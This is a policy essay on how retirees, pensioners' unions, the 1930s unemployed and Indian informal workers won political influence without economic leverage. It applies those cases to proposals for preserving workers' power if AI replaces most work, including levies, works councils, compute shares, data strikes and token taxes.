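When Campbell wrote, about half of older Americans belonged to AARP, a membership group for people over 50. Its members tended to be better off than other retirees. Poorer people were more likely to go to senior centers and subsidized meals, many of them run by a federal agency. A study from the 1960s found that 68 percent of people in old-age clubs thought older people should organize to demand their rights, compared with 39 percent of similar people outside the clubs. People who already held that view may have been more likely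 to join. Still, these places served some of the same purpose as a union hall, because people who came for lunch or company also heard about politics.

Political parties also helped by contacting poor retirees about as often as rich ones. Among younger people, they contacted the rich more often. Campbell adds in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that class and race make less difference to political participation among older Americans than in other age groups.

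Older people have used their influence mostly to protect what they had. In May 1981, the Reagan administration proposed deep cuts to Social Security benefits for people who retired early, and within two weeks the Senate voted 96 to 0 against them. Two years later, with the program close to running out of money, Congress delayed one cost-of-living increase for current retirees by six months and began taxing some benefits of better-off recipients. But it raised the full retirement age only for people who were then 45 or younger.

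Retirees have kept this protection for more than 40 years, but it will soon be tested again. In 2025, the program's trustees projected that its retirement fund would run short in 2033, which would cut payments by almost a quarter unless Congress acted first.

### Italian pensioners' unions

Many Italians stay in the labor movement after they retire. The three main union federations, CGIL, CISL and UIL, each have a separate union for pensioners. In 1999, pensioners made up 48 percent of the three federations' combined membership and 55 percent of the membership of CGIL, the largest, according to *Reconsidering Seniority Bias* (Anderson and Lynch, 2007). They supplied a substantial part of the federations' budgets and many votes at elections, but they could not stop production by striking.

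The federations gave pensioners fewer seats on their governing bodies than pensioners' numbers justified. They also encouraged the pensioners' unions to become the federations' specialists on welfare policy, and over time these unions built an expert staff that argued confidently about pensions.

Anderson and Lynch conclude that pensioners' influence depends more on how unions organize them than on how many there are. In Germany, about one in five members of the main union federation was retired, but retirees stayed in the union of their old industry and had no body of their own at the top of the federation. Many retired metalworkers kept their membership for cheap insurance and leisure activities and had little say in union policy.

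In 1994, Silvio Berlusconi's government tried to cut pensions without the unions' agreement. Under its plan, the pensions of people who had already retired would have risen more slowly than prices. *Public Sector Reform and Union Participation* (Baccaro and Locke, 1996) reports that about three million workers joined a four-hour general strike in October and around 1.5 million people demonstrated in Rome in November. The union federations called a longer strike for December 2. The night before, the government dropped its most important cuts, and it resigned later that month.

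The next government, under Lamberto Dini, negotiated with the federations for three months. Its 1995 reform tied pensions to what each person had paid in and gradually ended the right to retire after 35 years of contributions regardless of age. The new rules applied in full only to people starting their first job. Workers with at least 18 years of contributions kept most of the old rules, and current pensioners lost little. The reform was expected to save about as much as the plan that had brought millions of people into the streets.

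Before accepting the deal, the federations held workplace meetings across the country and then a vote, in which 91 percent of pensioners and 58 percent of active workers supported the reform. Baccaro (2002), in *Negotiating the Italian Pension Reform with the Unions*, argues that this open debate won consent, contrary to an older theory that such deals require leaders who can control their members.

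The reform would have passed on the votes of active workers alone, and workers' strikes had stopped the harsher plan the year before. When the two groups disagreed over pension reforms in 1968 and 1978, the pensioners' unions supported the reforms and unions of active workers blocked them. Pensioners had a real voice inside the federations, but on this evidence they got their way only when people who could strike supported or at least accepted what they wanted.

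The arrangement lasted for several years. Eurofound's *Welfare reform results from negotiations between government and trade unions* (1997) describes how the government again negotiated pension changes with the three federations in 1997. Berlusconi abandoned the practice after he returned to power in 2001, and the pensioners' unions lost influence. In December 2011, during a debt crisis, Mario Monti's government canceled two years of inflation increases for all but the smaller pensions, and the unions could not prevent it. The Constitutional Court struck down the freeze in 2015, and although the government then repaid only part of the money, pensioners by that point got more help from a legal right than from their place in the unions.

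### The unemployed in 1930s America

The number of unemployed Americans rose from about 4 million in January 1930 to at least 12 million in March 1933. Unemployed people could not strike, but they could make a city hard to govern. In *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter from their 1977 book, Piven and Cloward (2009) describe crowds that carried evicted families' furniture back indoors and occupied the relief offices that gave out public aid.

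Unemployed people also had a little economic leverage, because employers often used them to replace strikers. In Toledo in 1934, thousands of unemployed people supported strikers at an auto parts company instead of replacing them, and the company gave in. If nobody's work is needed, the unemployed lose this leverage too.

The first groups of the unemployed were very loosely organized. The Communist Party's Unemployed Councils had no dues or formal members until 1934 and were active mostly at demonstrations. Socialists and other radicals built rival groups. Trade unions generally avoided these groups and dropped members who could no longer pay dues.

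A typical action began when someone whom the relief office had turned away went to a meeting. A group then went back to the office and refused to leave until the person got food or rent money. In New York, observers watched five relief offices for 30 days and recorded 196 demands from groups of the unemployed. Officials granted 107 of them.

Larger protests also worked. After police killed three people at an eviction protest in Chicago in August 1931, the mayor suspended evictions. When the city cut relief by half the next year, 25,000 people marched through downtown, and officials borrowed money to reverse the cut. Spending on relief helped push many cities toward bankruptcy, so mayors and local business leaders lobbied Washington for money. In May 1933, two months after Franklin Roosevelt took office, Congress set up a federal relief program. By the winter of 1934, about 20 million people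 were receiving relief, and the average monthly payment per family rose from $15 in May 1933 to $29 two years later.

Protest was only one cause of this. Roosevelt had just won in a landslide, and any government would have struggled to ignore so many people in need. But several states paid their share of the program only after crowds of unemployed people marched on or stormed their legislatures.

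The gains did not last. New York's relief offices limited delegations to between three and five people and refused to give out any relief while a delegation was in the building. Chicago barred groups of the unemployed from its relief stations and sent their representatives to a separate office far away. Meanwhile, the radical groups merged into a national organization, the Workers' Alliance of America, which claimed 600,000 members by the end of 1936. By then the federal government had replaced direct relief with public jobs through the Works Progress Administration (WPA). In 1936 there were only about 2.5 million of these jobs while nearly 10 million people were still unemployed, and New Jersey gave some people licenses to beg.

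The WPA created its own constituency, since the people it employed could organize much as other workers did. *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2016) examines how the program shaped the politics of the unemployed from 1935 to 1941. This constituency was short-lived, as the Alliance broke up in the early 1940s and the WPA closed in 1943, when war production had created plenty of jobs.

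### Whether organizing weakened the unemployed

Piven and Cloward argue that the unemployed won by disruption and that organizing helped defeat them. People joined local groups because a visit to the relief office could get them money the same day. When leaders accepted formal complaint procedures and turned to lobbying, they could no longer get people same-day money. Their followers drifted away, and officials had less to fear.

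The timing fits, but over the same years business improved, cities' finances recovered and public support for relief fell. Protest also became less effective. In 1936, unemployed people stormed a city hall in Massachusetts and 5,000 marched on New Jersey's state house, with little effect on Washington by Piven and Cloward's own account. The same tactics that had frightened officials in 1932 did much less once those officials felt secure. This is consistent with Piven and Cloward's broader view that protest works best when politicians are already vulnerable, but it makes the leaders' choices look less important.

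*Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, a critique in the magazine Dissent, adds that disruption can backfire. The largest strike wave in American history, in 1946 and 1947, led Congress to pass the Taft-Hartley Act, which allowed states to adopt right-to-work laws and is still in force. Those strikers had far more economic leverage than the unemployed ever did.

Piven later gave elections more weight. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2020), she described protest and electoral power as complementary, because protesters are more likely to succeed when some elected officials sympathize with them. That sympathy can be false, as it was in Seattle. In 1932, about a third of the city's voters belonged to a league of the unemployed, and they helped elect John Dore as mayor by a record margin. Dore then took control of relief away from the league and threatened to use machine guns on demonstrators.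 The league had no good way to hold him to his promises until the next election.

### Informal workers in India

Most Indian workers are informal, meaning they have no secure contract and little legal protection. They include construction laborers and women who roll cheap cigarettes at home. Other people need their work, so they have some economic leverage. But employers can replace them easily, and few can afford to lose a day's pay.

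In a 2013 book based on 300 interviews with workers, officials and union leaders, the sociologist Rina Agarwala argues that many informal workers in India have turned to their votes. They demand schooling, housing and healthcare from the state more than higher wages and job security from employers. Agarwala writes in an article for CASI, a center for Indian studies at the University of Pennsylvania, that workers who make demands on the government can keep earning because they don't have to confront an employer or interrupt production.

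These workers organize in neighborhoods, which also reaches family members who share the work. WIEGO, a network that supports informal workers, summarizes a study of seven such organizations, six of them registered trade unions. The organizations at first wanted the government to mediate between them and employers. After their efforts with employers failed, they began to make demands on the state directly.

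Their main achievement is a system of welfare boards, which state governments run with representatives of workers and employers. In construction, a levy of 1 to 2 percent on building costs pays for benefits such as school scholarships. Workers have to register to qualify, and unions often help them do it. That help gives workers a personal reason to join a union, which reduces the free-rider problem.

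Agarwala (2006), in *From work to welfare*, found that organizations won most in states where populist parties governed and were opening the economy to markets. They won least under parties with a fixed program, such as the Communist Party of India (Marxist). One possible reason is that the populist parties had to compete for poor people's votes, while the communist party could take those votes for granted. But governments that want investment may also value cheap, flexible labor and be willing to pay something to keep it available, in which case the workers' influence still came partly from the need for their labor.

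Informal workers in India still make demands on employers as well as the state, and those who work under contractors still seek higher wages (Agarwala 2013). Agarwala (2017) warns against treating workers' interests and citizens' interests as separate. India is therefore better evidence that people can gain from the state without striking than that they can do so when nobody needs their work.

Some of the boards have lasted for decades, but winning a law has often been easier than getting the benefits. A 2008 national law called for boards to cover informal workers more generally. IDR (2025) reported that these boards were still not fully operating about 15 years later.

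### Who paid for the benefits

In all four cases, most of the money came from other people's work. This is the obvious objection to using them as evidence about a future in which AI does most of the work, and pensions show how serious it is. In a pay-as-you-go system like Italy's, today's workers pay for today's pensions. Baccaro and Locke give a formula for balancing such a system, which can be rearranged as:

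contribution rate = (average pension ÷ average wage) × (pensioners ÷ workers)

Suppose the average pension is 65 percent of the average wage. Italy's largest pension fund had 2.62 workers for each pensioner in 1963, so workers would have had to contribute about 25 percent of their wages. By 1994, it had only 1.1 workers per pensioner, and the same pension would have required 59 percent. With one worker for every two pensioners, the rate would be an impossible 130 percent, and the government would have to find money elsewhere well before that point.

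This history also suggests that dependents can keep their influence as they become more expensive. The number of workers per pensioner in Italy fell by more than half, yet pensions rose faster than prices through the 1960s and 1970s, and governments borrowed to cover much of the shortfall. Even the 1995 reform mostly spared people already receiving pensions. Italian pensioners lost much less than they would be expected to if political influence depended only on economic contribution.

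Workers had reason to pay for public pensions because they expected to draw them one day, and many would otherwise have had to support their parents. The owners of AI companies would not need a public pension, so they would have less reason to pay for one. Oil states have shown that governments can fund benefits without taxing workers, though in most of them a ruler decides how much people get.

If AI replaced most workers, the people who needed support would be a majority of voters, which neither retirees nor the unemployed have been nationally. That could make them stronger than any of these four groups. But supporting so many people would cost far more, and those who paid for it would have more reason to weaken elections.

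Pensioners' second advantage was that they could claim to have earned their benefits. American workers pay a Social Security tax on their wages, and Roosevelt believed that these contributions gave them a "legal, moral, and political right" to a pension. Benefits are less closely linked to contributions than many believe, but Campbell argues that the link spares pensioners the shame that surrounds programs for the poor.

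The unemployed of the 1930s had no such claim at first. Someone who never gets a job because AI does the work would have no contributions to point to either. When the Depression began, the constitutions of 14 states denied the vote to paupers, meaning people who lived on public aid. Among people who applied for relief in San Francisco and Alameda County in 1932, nearly two-thirds had waited at least a year after the family's main earner lost a regular job. But shame about needing aid faded as unemployment spread. By the mid-1930s, Harry Hopkins, who ran federal relief, was calling the unemployed "the finest people in the land." If most people lost their jobs to AI, few would blame themselves.

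### What people say they would do with their time

People without jobs would at least have time to organize. Campbell found that older Americans had more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with about 5 hours for people aged 35 to 49. It is unknown whether working-age people would use such time for politics, but a recent survey asked how they would spend it.

For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. Jacobs sorted most of the workers by what they valued most about their jobs, then asked what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. People could choose several activities.

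| What people value most in work | Share of workers sorted | Would volunteer or care for others | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would not quit even for 120% of their salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 46% | 39% | 14% |
| Purpose and learning | 33% | 57% | 46% | 23% |
| Community | 23% | 51% | 46% | 17% |
| Status | 17% | 45% | 55% | 17% |

About half of these workers said they would volunteer or care for others. Among those who mainly valued pay, 79 percent chose leisure or travel, but almost half of them also chose volunteering or care. Every group therefore included people who expected to help others.

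The last column comes from a separate question, in which Jacobs offered people a guaranteed income for quitting their jobs. About three-quarters said they would quit for their current salary or less, which would also mean giving up their economic leverage. Another 20 percent refused even 120 percent of their salary. Those who thought AI was likely to replace them would accept less, perhaps because they expected to lose the job anyway.

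The Indian answers should be read with particular caution because the survey was online and 77 percent of its Indian respondents had a university degree. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about the laborers and home workers Agarwala studied.

Stated plans are weak evidence about organizing in any country, because people can easily tell a survey that they would volunteer, and they often do less than they intend. The category also combines caring for a grandchild with all kinds of volunteering, most of which has nothing to do with politics. Older Americans had free time too, but they became a political force around a benefit they depended on, and they had places to meet and parties that asked for their votes.

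## What could be rebuilt without bargaining power

Unions also relied on dues, meetings with employers, the ability to withhold work, and governments' need for the taxes on their members' wages. Free time would not give people without jobs any of these. Writers on AI and labor have proposed substitutes for all of them. The table shows who would have to agree to each proposal and who could later end it.

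| Proposal | What people would hold | Who has to agree | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker levy | Money to spend on an organization they choose | The legislature | A later legislature, or the officials who decide which organizations qualify |
| Works councils and board seats | A vote or a right to be consulted at their company | The legislature, and in some cases the employer | A later legislature, or an employer that shrinks or reorganizes |
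| Wage boards | Seats on a public body that sets standards for an industry | The government | A later government |
| Compute sharing | Control over a small part of the country's computing capacity | The government and the owners of data centers | The government, or whoever runs the data centers |
| Withholding data | The right to refuse the use of their work, voice or face | Many other people, plus a court or employer that enforces the refusal | The legislature, or AI companies that stop needing new data |
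| Token tax | Nothing directly, only a claim on public money | The legislature, and perhaps foreign governments | A later legislature |

### Members and money

*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes the most direct replacement for union dues. Its "worker support levy" would enroll workers automatically and build a shared fund for training and representation. Each worker could use a digital wallet to spend the money on union membership, a training course or legal help, as long as the provider met certain standards.

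British employers must automatically enroll most of their staff in a workplace pension, though staff can opt out. IPPR's *Automatic enrolment for the people?* reports that participation among employees in their twenties tripled at the affected employers, and suggests enrolling people in unions in the same way. But pension savers get their own money back, while much of what a union wins goes to everyone it represents, including workers who opt out.

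The wallet could bring back the free-rider problem. If it holds £100 a year, a worker who spends the money on a course gets the whole benefit, while a worker who gives it to a campaigning organization shares the benefit with millions of people. Organizations would probably have to attract money by offering personal services and do their political work on the side, much as Olson thought unions did.

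Who pays the levy also matters. If 30 million employees earned £35,000 on average, a levy of 0.1 percent of pay would raise £1.05 billion a year. If AI cut total pay in half, the levy would raise only £525 million, just as more people needed help. A levy on AI companies' revenue would avoid this problem, but those companies would have good reason to lobby against it.

A hostile government might leave the levy in place but tighten the standards for receiving it, as Wisconsin did when it required unions to win an election every year. Ahlquist and Ntounias expect unions with legal privileges to be cautious, and organizations that depended on the levy would have the same reason to stay quiet.

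Workers do seem to want more influence. In a survey IPPR (2026) published in May, half of workers said they had no say in decisions about AI at work. One in five said AI was making their job worse, and one in 25 said they had already lost a job because of it. These answers do not show that people would spend money on an organization when they could take a free course instead.

Some organizations already represent workers without bargaining for them. Marty Manley's essay for American Compass cites an MIT count of at least 246 American worker centers in 2021. These community groups help low-wage workers with problems such as unpaid wages. One of them, the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, pressed fast-food and grocery chains to pay slightly more for produce and to buy only from farms that guarantee rights such as access to water and shade. It targeted these buyers, partly through consumer boycotts,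 because the farmworkers had little leverage over the farms. People without jobs could also join a boycott, but only if they had money to spend.

### Seats in decisions

Manley once represented a union on the board of a steel company and found that workers benefited from having someone they trusted explain how the company was doing. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Tammy Baldwin have proposed letting employees elect 40 percent of the board at companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue. Some conservatives also support board seats for workers. But shareholders' representatives could still outvote the workers, as they can in Germany, where research found no clear effect of worker seats on wages.

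Works councils face a legal obstacle in the United States because the Wagner Act forbids employers to fund worker organizations. The rule is meant to stop employers from setting up unions they control. Manley wants Congress to exempt works councils, as a 2024 bill from then-Senators Marco Rubio and J.D. Vance would have done. Unions have often distrusted such bodies as rivals. As a leader of the Machinists Union, Manley once tried to block a participation scheme by making a dozen unreasonable demands, but an executive agreed to all of them.

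A council or board seat covers one company, and Manley points out that a unionized company may refuse to bargain over new technology because its competitors would not have to follow the same rules. Wage boards avoid this problem by bringing together representatives of workers, employers and the government to set pay, hours or training for a whole industry. In 2015, a New York board recommended a $15 minimum wage for fast-food workers, almost none of whom had a union contract, and the state adopted it in stages. The workers had held short strikes and protests, but the board existed because the governor's administration chose to convene it.

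Several American think tanks now want similar rules for AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026, proposes industry boards and sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is not always enough to protect people when technology changes.

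Nearly all of these seats belong to people who have a job. An industry board could more easily keep a place for the industry's former workers, since it does not depend on any one company's payroll. But those workers would have nothing to withhold if the other members ignored them.

### What unions have won on AI

Unions have won some say over AI through ordinary bargaining. One of the most ambitious agreements covers about 62,000 nurses, technicians and other employees of Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider and insurer. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) has a task force of five union and five management members discuss AI projects that affect at least two of the company's regions. It also requires Kaiser to tell the unions about any new AI system that monitors productivity or performance.

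The task force can only make recommendations. The AI article does not ban layoffs, although it refers to an existing agreement on employment and income security. Disputes over the monitoring rule fall under local contracts, not the national one.

Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed more than 150 hours of talks on AI, which they describe in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Kochan had earlier presented a plan for involving workers to both sides, so the study is not fully independent. The hardest question was when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from the moment managers identified a problem that AI might solve. Managers worried about confidentiality and pointed out that many parts of the company chose technology separately. The final text calls for employees' input throughout a process that "may include" identifying problems, which leaves the question partly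 open.

Kochan and colleagues conclude that workers need leverage as well as formal structures, and Kaiser Permanente's employees had both. Kaiser Permanente (2026) reported in April that the employees had ratified their contracts after two work stoppages, one of them a five-week strike in California and Hawaii. The two sides had already agreed on the contract text on AI in August 2025, so the strikes did not directly produce it. But managers knew throughout the AI talks that the employees could strike.

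Other contracts address jobs more directly. A toolkit from the teachers' union AFT (2026) quotes a new agreement at Eastern Illinois University, which bars the university from laying off people in union-represented positions "as a direct result" of using generative AI. The university could still blame a layoff on its budget, or leave a job empty when someone retires. Companies that installed robots often cut their workforce in a similar way, by hiring fewer people.

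The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a rule requiring studios to get an actor's consent before replacing them with an AI replica. At the video game company ZeniMax, managers must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Politico's managers introduced AI reporting tools without the union's permission. The tools made errors, and managers dismantled them after reporters took the dispute to arbitration. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, counted between 85 and 90 contracts with AI provisions by mid-2026.

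Even a tiny workplace can get such a clause. A contract for seven employees at a Washington bookstore allows AI to enhance their work but not replace it. Staff at their national union supplied the wording, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*. The booksellers have little leverage over the publishing or technology industry, but they could use expertise the national union had paid for.

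Employers do not always agree to the AI clauses that unions want. Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (October 2026) described an arbitration ruling that showed employers resisting them.

### How many workers these contracts reach

Most workers have no such contract. The best American estimate comes from the early-2025 survey of union members that Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues also used to study political contact. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) reports that about 38 percent of them said their contract had at least one rule on automated management or surveillance. Since only a tenth of American employees belong to a union, this comes to about 4 percent of all employees:

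38% of members × 10% of employees = 3.8% of employees

More than 40 percent of the members were unsure what their contract said, so the true share could be much higher. But even if every union contract had such a rule, it would cover only about one employee in nine. The rules are also weaker than protection against losing a job. The most common one required employers to notify workers before introducing a monitoring tool, and the least common gave workers access to the data.

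Union coverage is especially low in some of the occupations that current AI could affect most. Axios reports that unions represent about 36 percent of employees in education and libraries, but only 4.4 percent in computer occupations and 1.1 percent in finance.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on November 30, 2026, recommends making it easier to form unions, including through the PRO Act, a long-stalled bill that would strengthen the right to organize. That could extend AI clauses in union contracts to many more people. But it would work by rebuilding bargaining power, so it would do little for people who had no employer to bargain with.

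### Something else to withhold

If people's work were no longer needed, they could perhaps withhold something else. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a plan for national security and advanced AI, suggests giving every citizen a share of the country's compute, the computing capacity that runs AI. Each person would have a unique key, and only they could activate their share or lease it to others. The plan compares this to workers' power to withhold their labor.

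Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest taxing AI services to fund rebates to citizens, but they worry that a government could later stop the payments. Alaska offers some evidence that such payments can last, since it has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. But residents could not prevent the governor from cutting the dividend roughly in half in 2016, a decision the state's highest court upheld.

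The p × d × Y formula gives a rough idea of the leverage that compute might provide. Suppose AI produces 90 percent of a country's output and citizens' keys control a fifth of its compute. If everyone withheld their share, output might fall by 18 percent. With total output at 100 and a 50 percent chance that people act together, the maximum concession is:

0.5 × 0.18 × 100 = 9

Nine is less than the 15 workers could win in the original example, but six times the 1.5 they could win after AI had replaced most work. The real number would probably be lower, because companies could move their most valuable tasks to the other four-fifths of the compute.

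People would still have to organize, because anyone who withheld their compute would lose the rent from it, as strikers lose their wages, and would be tempted to let others do it instead. A person who had already leased their share to a company for several years could not withhold it. Something similar happened in Russia in the early 1990s, when the government gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people needed money and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of buyers ended up with much of the wealth. A ban on long leases could reduce this risk, but would also make the compute less useful as a source of income.

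The key might also be easier to bypass than a strike. It works only if the chips are built to check for it, and a government or company that controlled the data centers could install chips without that check. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so the government would have to keep giving citizens a share of new ones, and could shrink that share each time. Employers could replace or threaten striking workers, but they had no similar way to take away workers' ability to refuse work. No country has tried the idea, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe it only briefly.

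Data is another possible source of leverage, because AI companies train their systems on what people write, record and do. In a "data strike," people would refuse to supply new data or demand that companies stop using their work. But companies keep their existing data, so a refusal would mainly affect future systems, whereas coal shortages hurt factories within weeks. One person's data can usually replace another's, so if half the people who write restaurant reviews stopped, an AI system could learn almost as much from the rest. Companies can also train their systems on AI-generated data.

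Withholding data is more effective when the data is hard to replace. A studio that wants a particular actor's face cannot use a stranger's, so the SAG-AFTRA consent rule lets actors withhold something the studio needs. But actors won that rule in 2023 by striking for almost four months, when film studios still needed them to show up for work. Their contract suggests that a group with economic leverage can use it to win a right over data, but it does not show that people could win such a right by withholding data alone.

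### Taxing AI to replace taxes on work

Governments get much of their revenue from wages, so they would need another source if AI did most of the work. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise from taxes on labor:

maximum labor tax revenue as a share of output = L ÷ (1 + εL)

L is the share of national income that goes to workers, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 1, the government can raise at most 37.5 percent of output when the labor share is 60 percent, about 17 percent when it is 20 percent, and less than 5 percent when it is 5 percent.

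Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to fill part of the gap. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and produce. AI companies often charge by the token. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to every dollar of tokens sold. The country where the customer lives would collect the tax, so countries without their own AI companies would get revenue too.

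The token tax is hard to enforce because AI companies know how many tokens their systems use and could report fewer. Cloud companies that run the systems would check the reported count against their own logs. If that failed, tax officials would charge a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would look inside the system. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods have not been worked out yet. Companies could also avoid the cloud companies' check by running AI on their own computers.

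Governments could instead tax the number of calculations, which may be easier to audit. But if engineers halved the calculations needed to write the same web page, the tax would fall by half, while a token tax would stay the same.

Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. A person who paid for a chatbot would owe the tax, but an insurance company that replaced clerks with AI apparently would not. The tax would therefore miss much of the AI that replaces workers and do little to discourage companies from replacing them. Exempting business use also seems inconsistent with the worry about companies that run their own AI, since most of them would use it for business.

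Foreign governments might object as well. When European countries taxed digital services, which American companies dominate, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act as a group, since it would be harder to punish the whole European Union than one of its members.

A token tax could also create the problem it is meant to solve. Irwin and colleagues worry that governments that depend on AI taxes would come to resemble oil states, and a successful token tax would make governments depend on that revenue.

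Taxing consumers may reduce the danger a little. A government collects more from such a tax when ordinary people can afford more, so it has some reason to keep them prosperous. That reason disappears if people's income comes from the government. If the government pays someone $1,000 and that person spends $100 on AI services, a 10 percent tax brings back $10. The other $990 has to come from elsewhere, probably from the owners of AI.

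The difference between Norway and most other oil states suggests that the kind of tax matters less than who decides how to spend the revenue. A token tax could pay for a levy fund or a basic income, but it would not give citizens any influence beyond what they already have through elections.

### How legislators talk about AI and work

Most of these proposals need a new law, so they depend on what legislators want. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms, then used a language model to pick out 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. In a sample checked by hand, the model's labels for which speeches were relevant matched the main human coder's 98 percent of the time.

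Legislators are paying more attention to AI. The share of speeches that touched on it rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. By then about a third of those speeches concerned work, but that was still only about 0.6 percent of all speeches.

The study sorted the policies that speakers mentioned into four groups:

| Policy | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Supporting and investing in AI | 55.2% |
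| Regulating or restricting AI, including through worker voice | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment benefits or basic income | 2.3% |

Works councils, wage boards and taxes that discourage companies from replacing workers would mostly fall into the second group. But the most common topic in that group was copyright and the protection of creative work, at 36 percent, while control over AI in the workplace made up only 13 percent.

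Parties disagreed most about whether AI was a threat. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described it as a threat to workers, while conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity. Social democrats described it as a threat about as often as an opportunity, and leaned toward supporting AI when they proposed policies. Unions therefore cannot assume that their traditional allies will back strict limits. Parties in government were somewhat more favorable to AI than parties in opposition.

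A legislator who praises investment in AI in speeches may still vote for a works council. Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could change the debate, perhaps by increasing support for compensation. This makes it harder to secure rights early, because legislators may become interested only after many people have lost their jobs and have less leverage.

### Securing rights while work is still needed

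If workers are going to lose their leverage, they have a reason to use it soon. Britain's union federation, the TUC, argues that workers in AI-exposed occupations have leverage now because companies still need their knowledge to reorganize work around AI. It cites Ford, which rehired experienced engineers after AI systems failed. Irwin and colleagues similarly want governments to pass a tax on AI while they still have an incentive to.

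The argument resembles Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote, in which poor people used a temporary threat to win a lasting right. Using the p × d × Y formula, suppose a new right would cost elites 5 a year and workers can currently force a concession of up to 15. If AI steadily reduces this limit to 1.5 over ten years, workers have a little more than seven years to win the right before the limit falls below 5. If the same decline takes 30 years, they have about 22.

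Seven years is a short time to build organizations. New American unions take 463 days on average to ratify their first contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the ‘First Contract’ Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). The House has passed a bill to speed this up, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-June 2026. Manley estimates that private-sector unions organize between 40,000 and 90,000 new workers a year, in a private labor market of about 135 million. Even at 90,000 a year, with no losses elsewhere, it would take 15 years to raise the share of private-sector workers in unions by one percentage point. Laws that covered whole industries could work much faster.

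The timing argument is more persuasive for some rights than others. A contract clause that protects jobs does little for someone who has already lost theirs, and it expires anyway, as the bookstore's contract does after three years. A share of compute, or money for an organization, could still be useful after the job was gone.

### Repeal and slow displacement

Governments can also take away rights that people won early. Once people could no longer force a concession of 5 a year, elites would save that amount by repealing the right. Many unions kept their legal rights after they lost strength, but Sweden's government weakened unions by raising insurance fees, and President Trump ended most federal employees' bargaining rights by executive order. A government would find it even easier to cancel a levy that few people used.

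Acting early therefore helps mainly if the right creates a group of people who will defend it, as Social Security did among American retirees. Among the proposals for AI, a levy that gave every worker something useful each year might build such a group, while few people would notice if a task force stopped meeting. Rights written into a constitution are harder to repeal, but they need much broader agreement to adopt.

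Another objection is that there may be plenty of time. Manley doubts confident forecasts of job losses and recalls that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would do any human work within 20 years. Simon's date was wrong, but that is weak evidence about today's much more capable systems. Manley's example of bank tellers is more useful. After banks introduced cash machines, the number of American tellers doubled from about 300,000 in 1970 to 600,000 in 2010, because banks opened more branches. Mobile banking then helped cut the number to around 347,000 by 2024.

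Bank tellers in 1990 would have had good reason to think that machines were no threat to them. If AI displaced workers slowly at first, they would have time to learn what it does to their jobs and could bargain over it with better information, but they might also conclude that they didn't need to bargain. If displacement then sped up, they would have less time than they expected.

If AI replaced only some workers, most people would keep their economic leverage and early action would matter less. Early action could also do harm, because a badly designed tax could discourage useful AI, and strict rules could push companies to automate sooner, as Presidente's research on robots suggests. People who had lost their jobs would still need help, and workers who kept theirs might bargain only for themselves, as the dockworkers did.

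Irwin and colleagues suggest that a token tax could take effect only once AI brings very large profits or economic growth, which would let governments act early without bearing all the costs early. Governments could design a levy or a basic income in the same way. But until such a law took effect, nobody would receive money from it, and few people would defend it. AI companies would know exactly when they would have to start paying, and could lobby for repeal before then.
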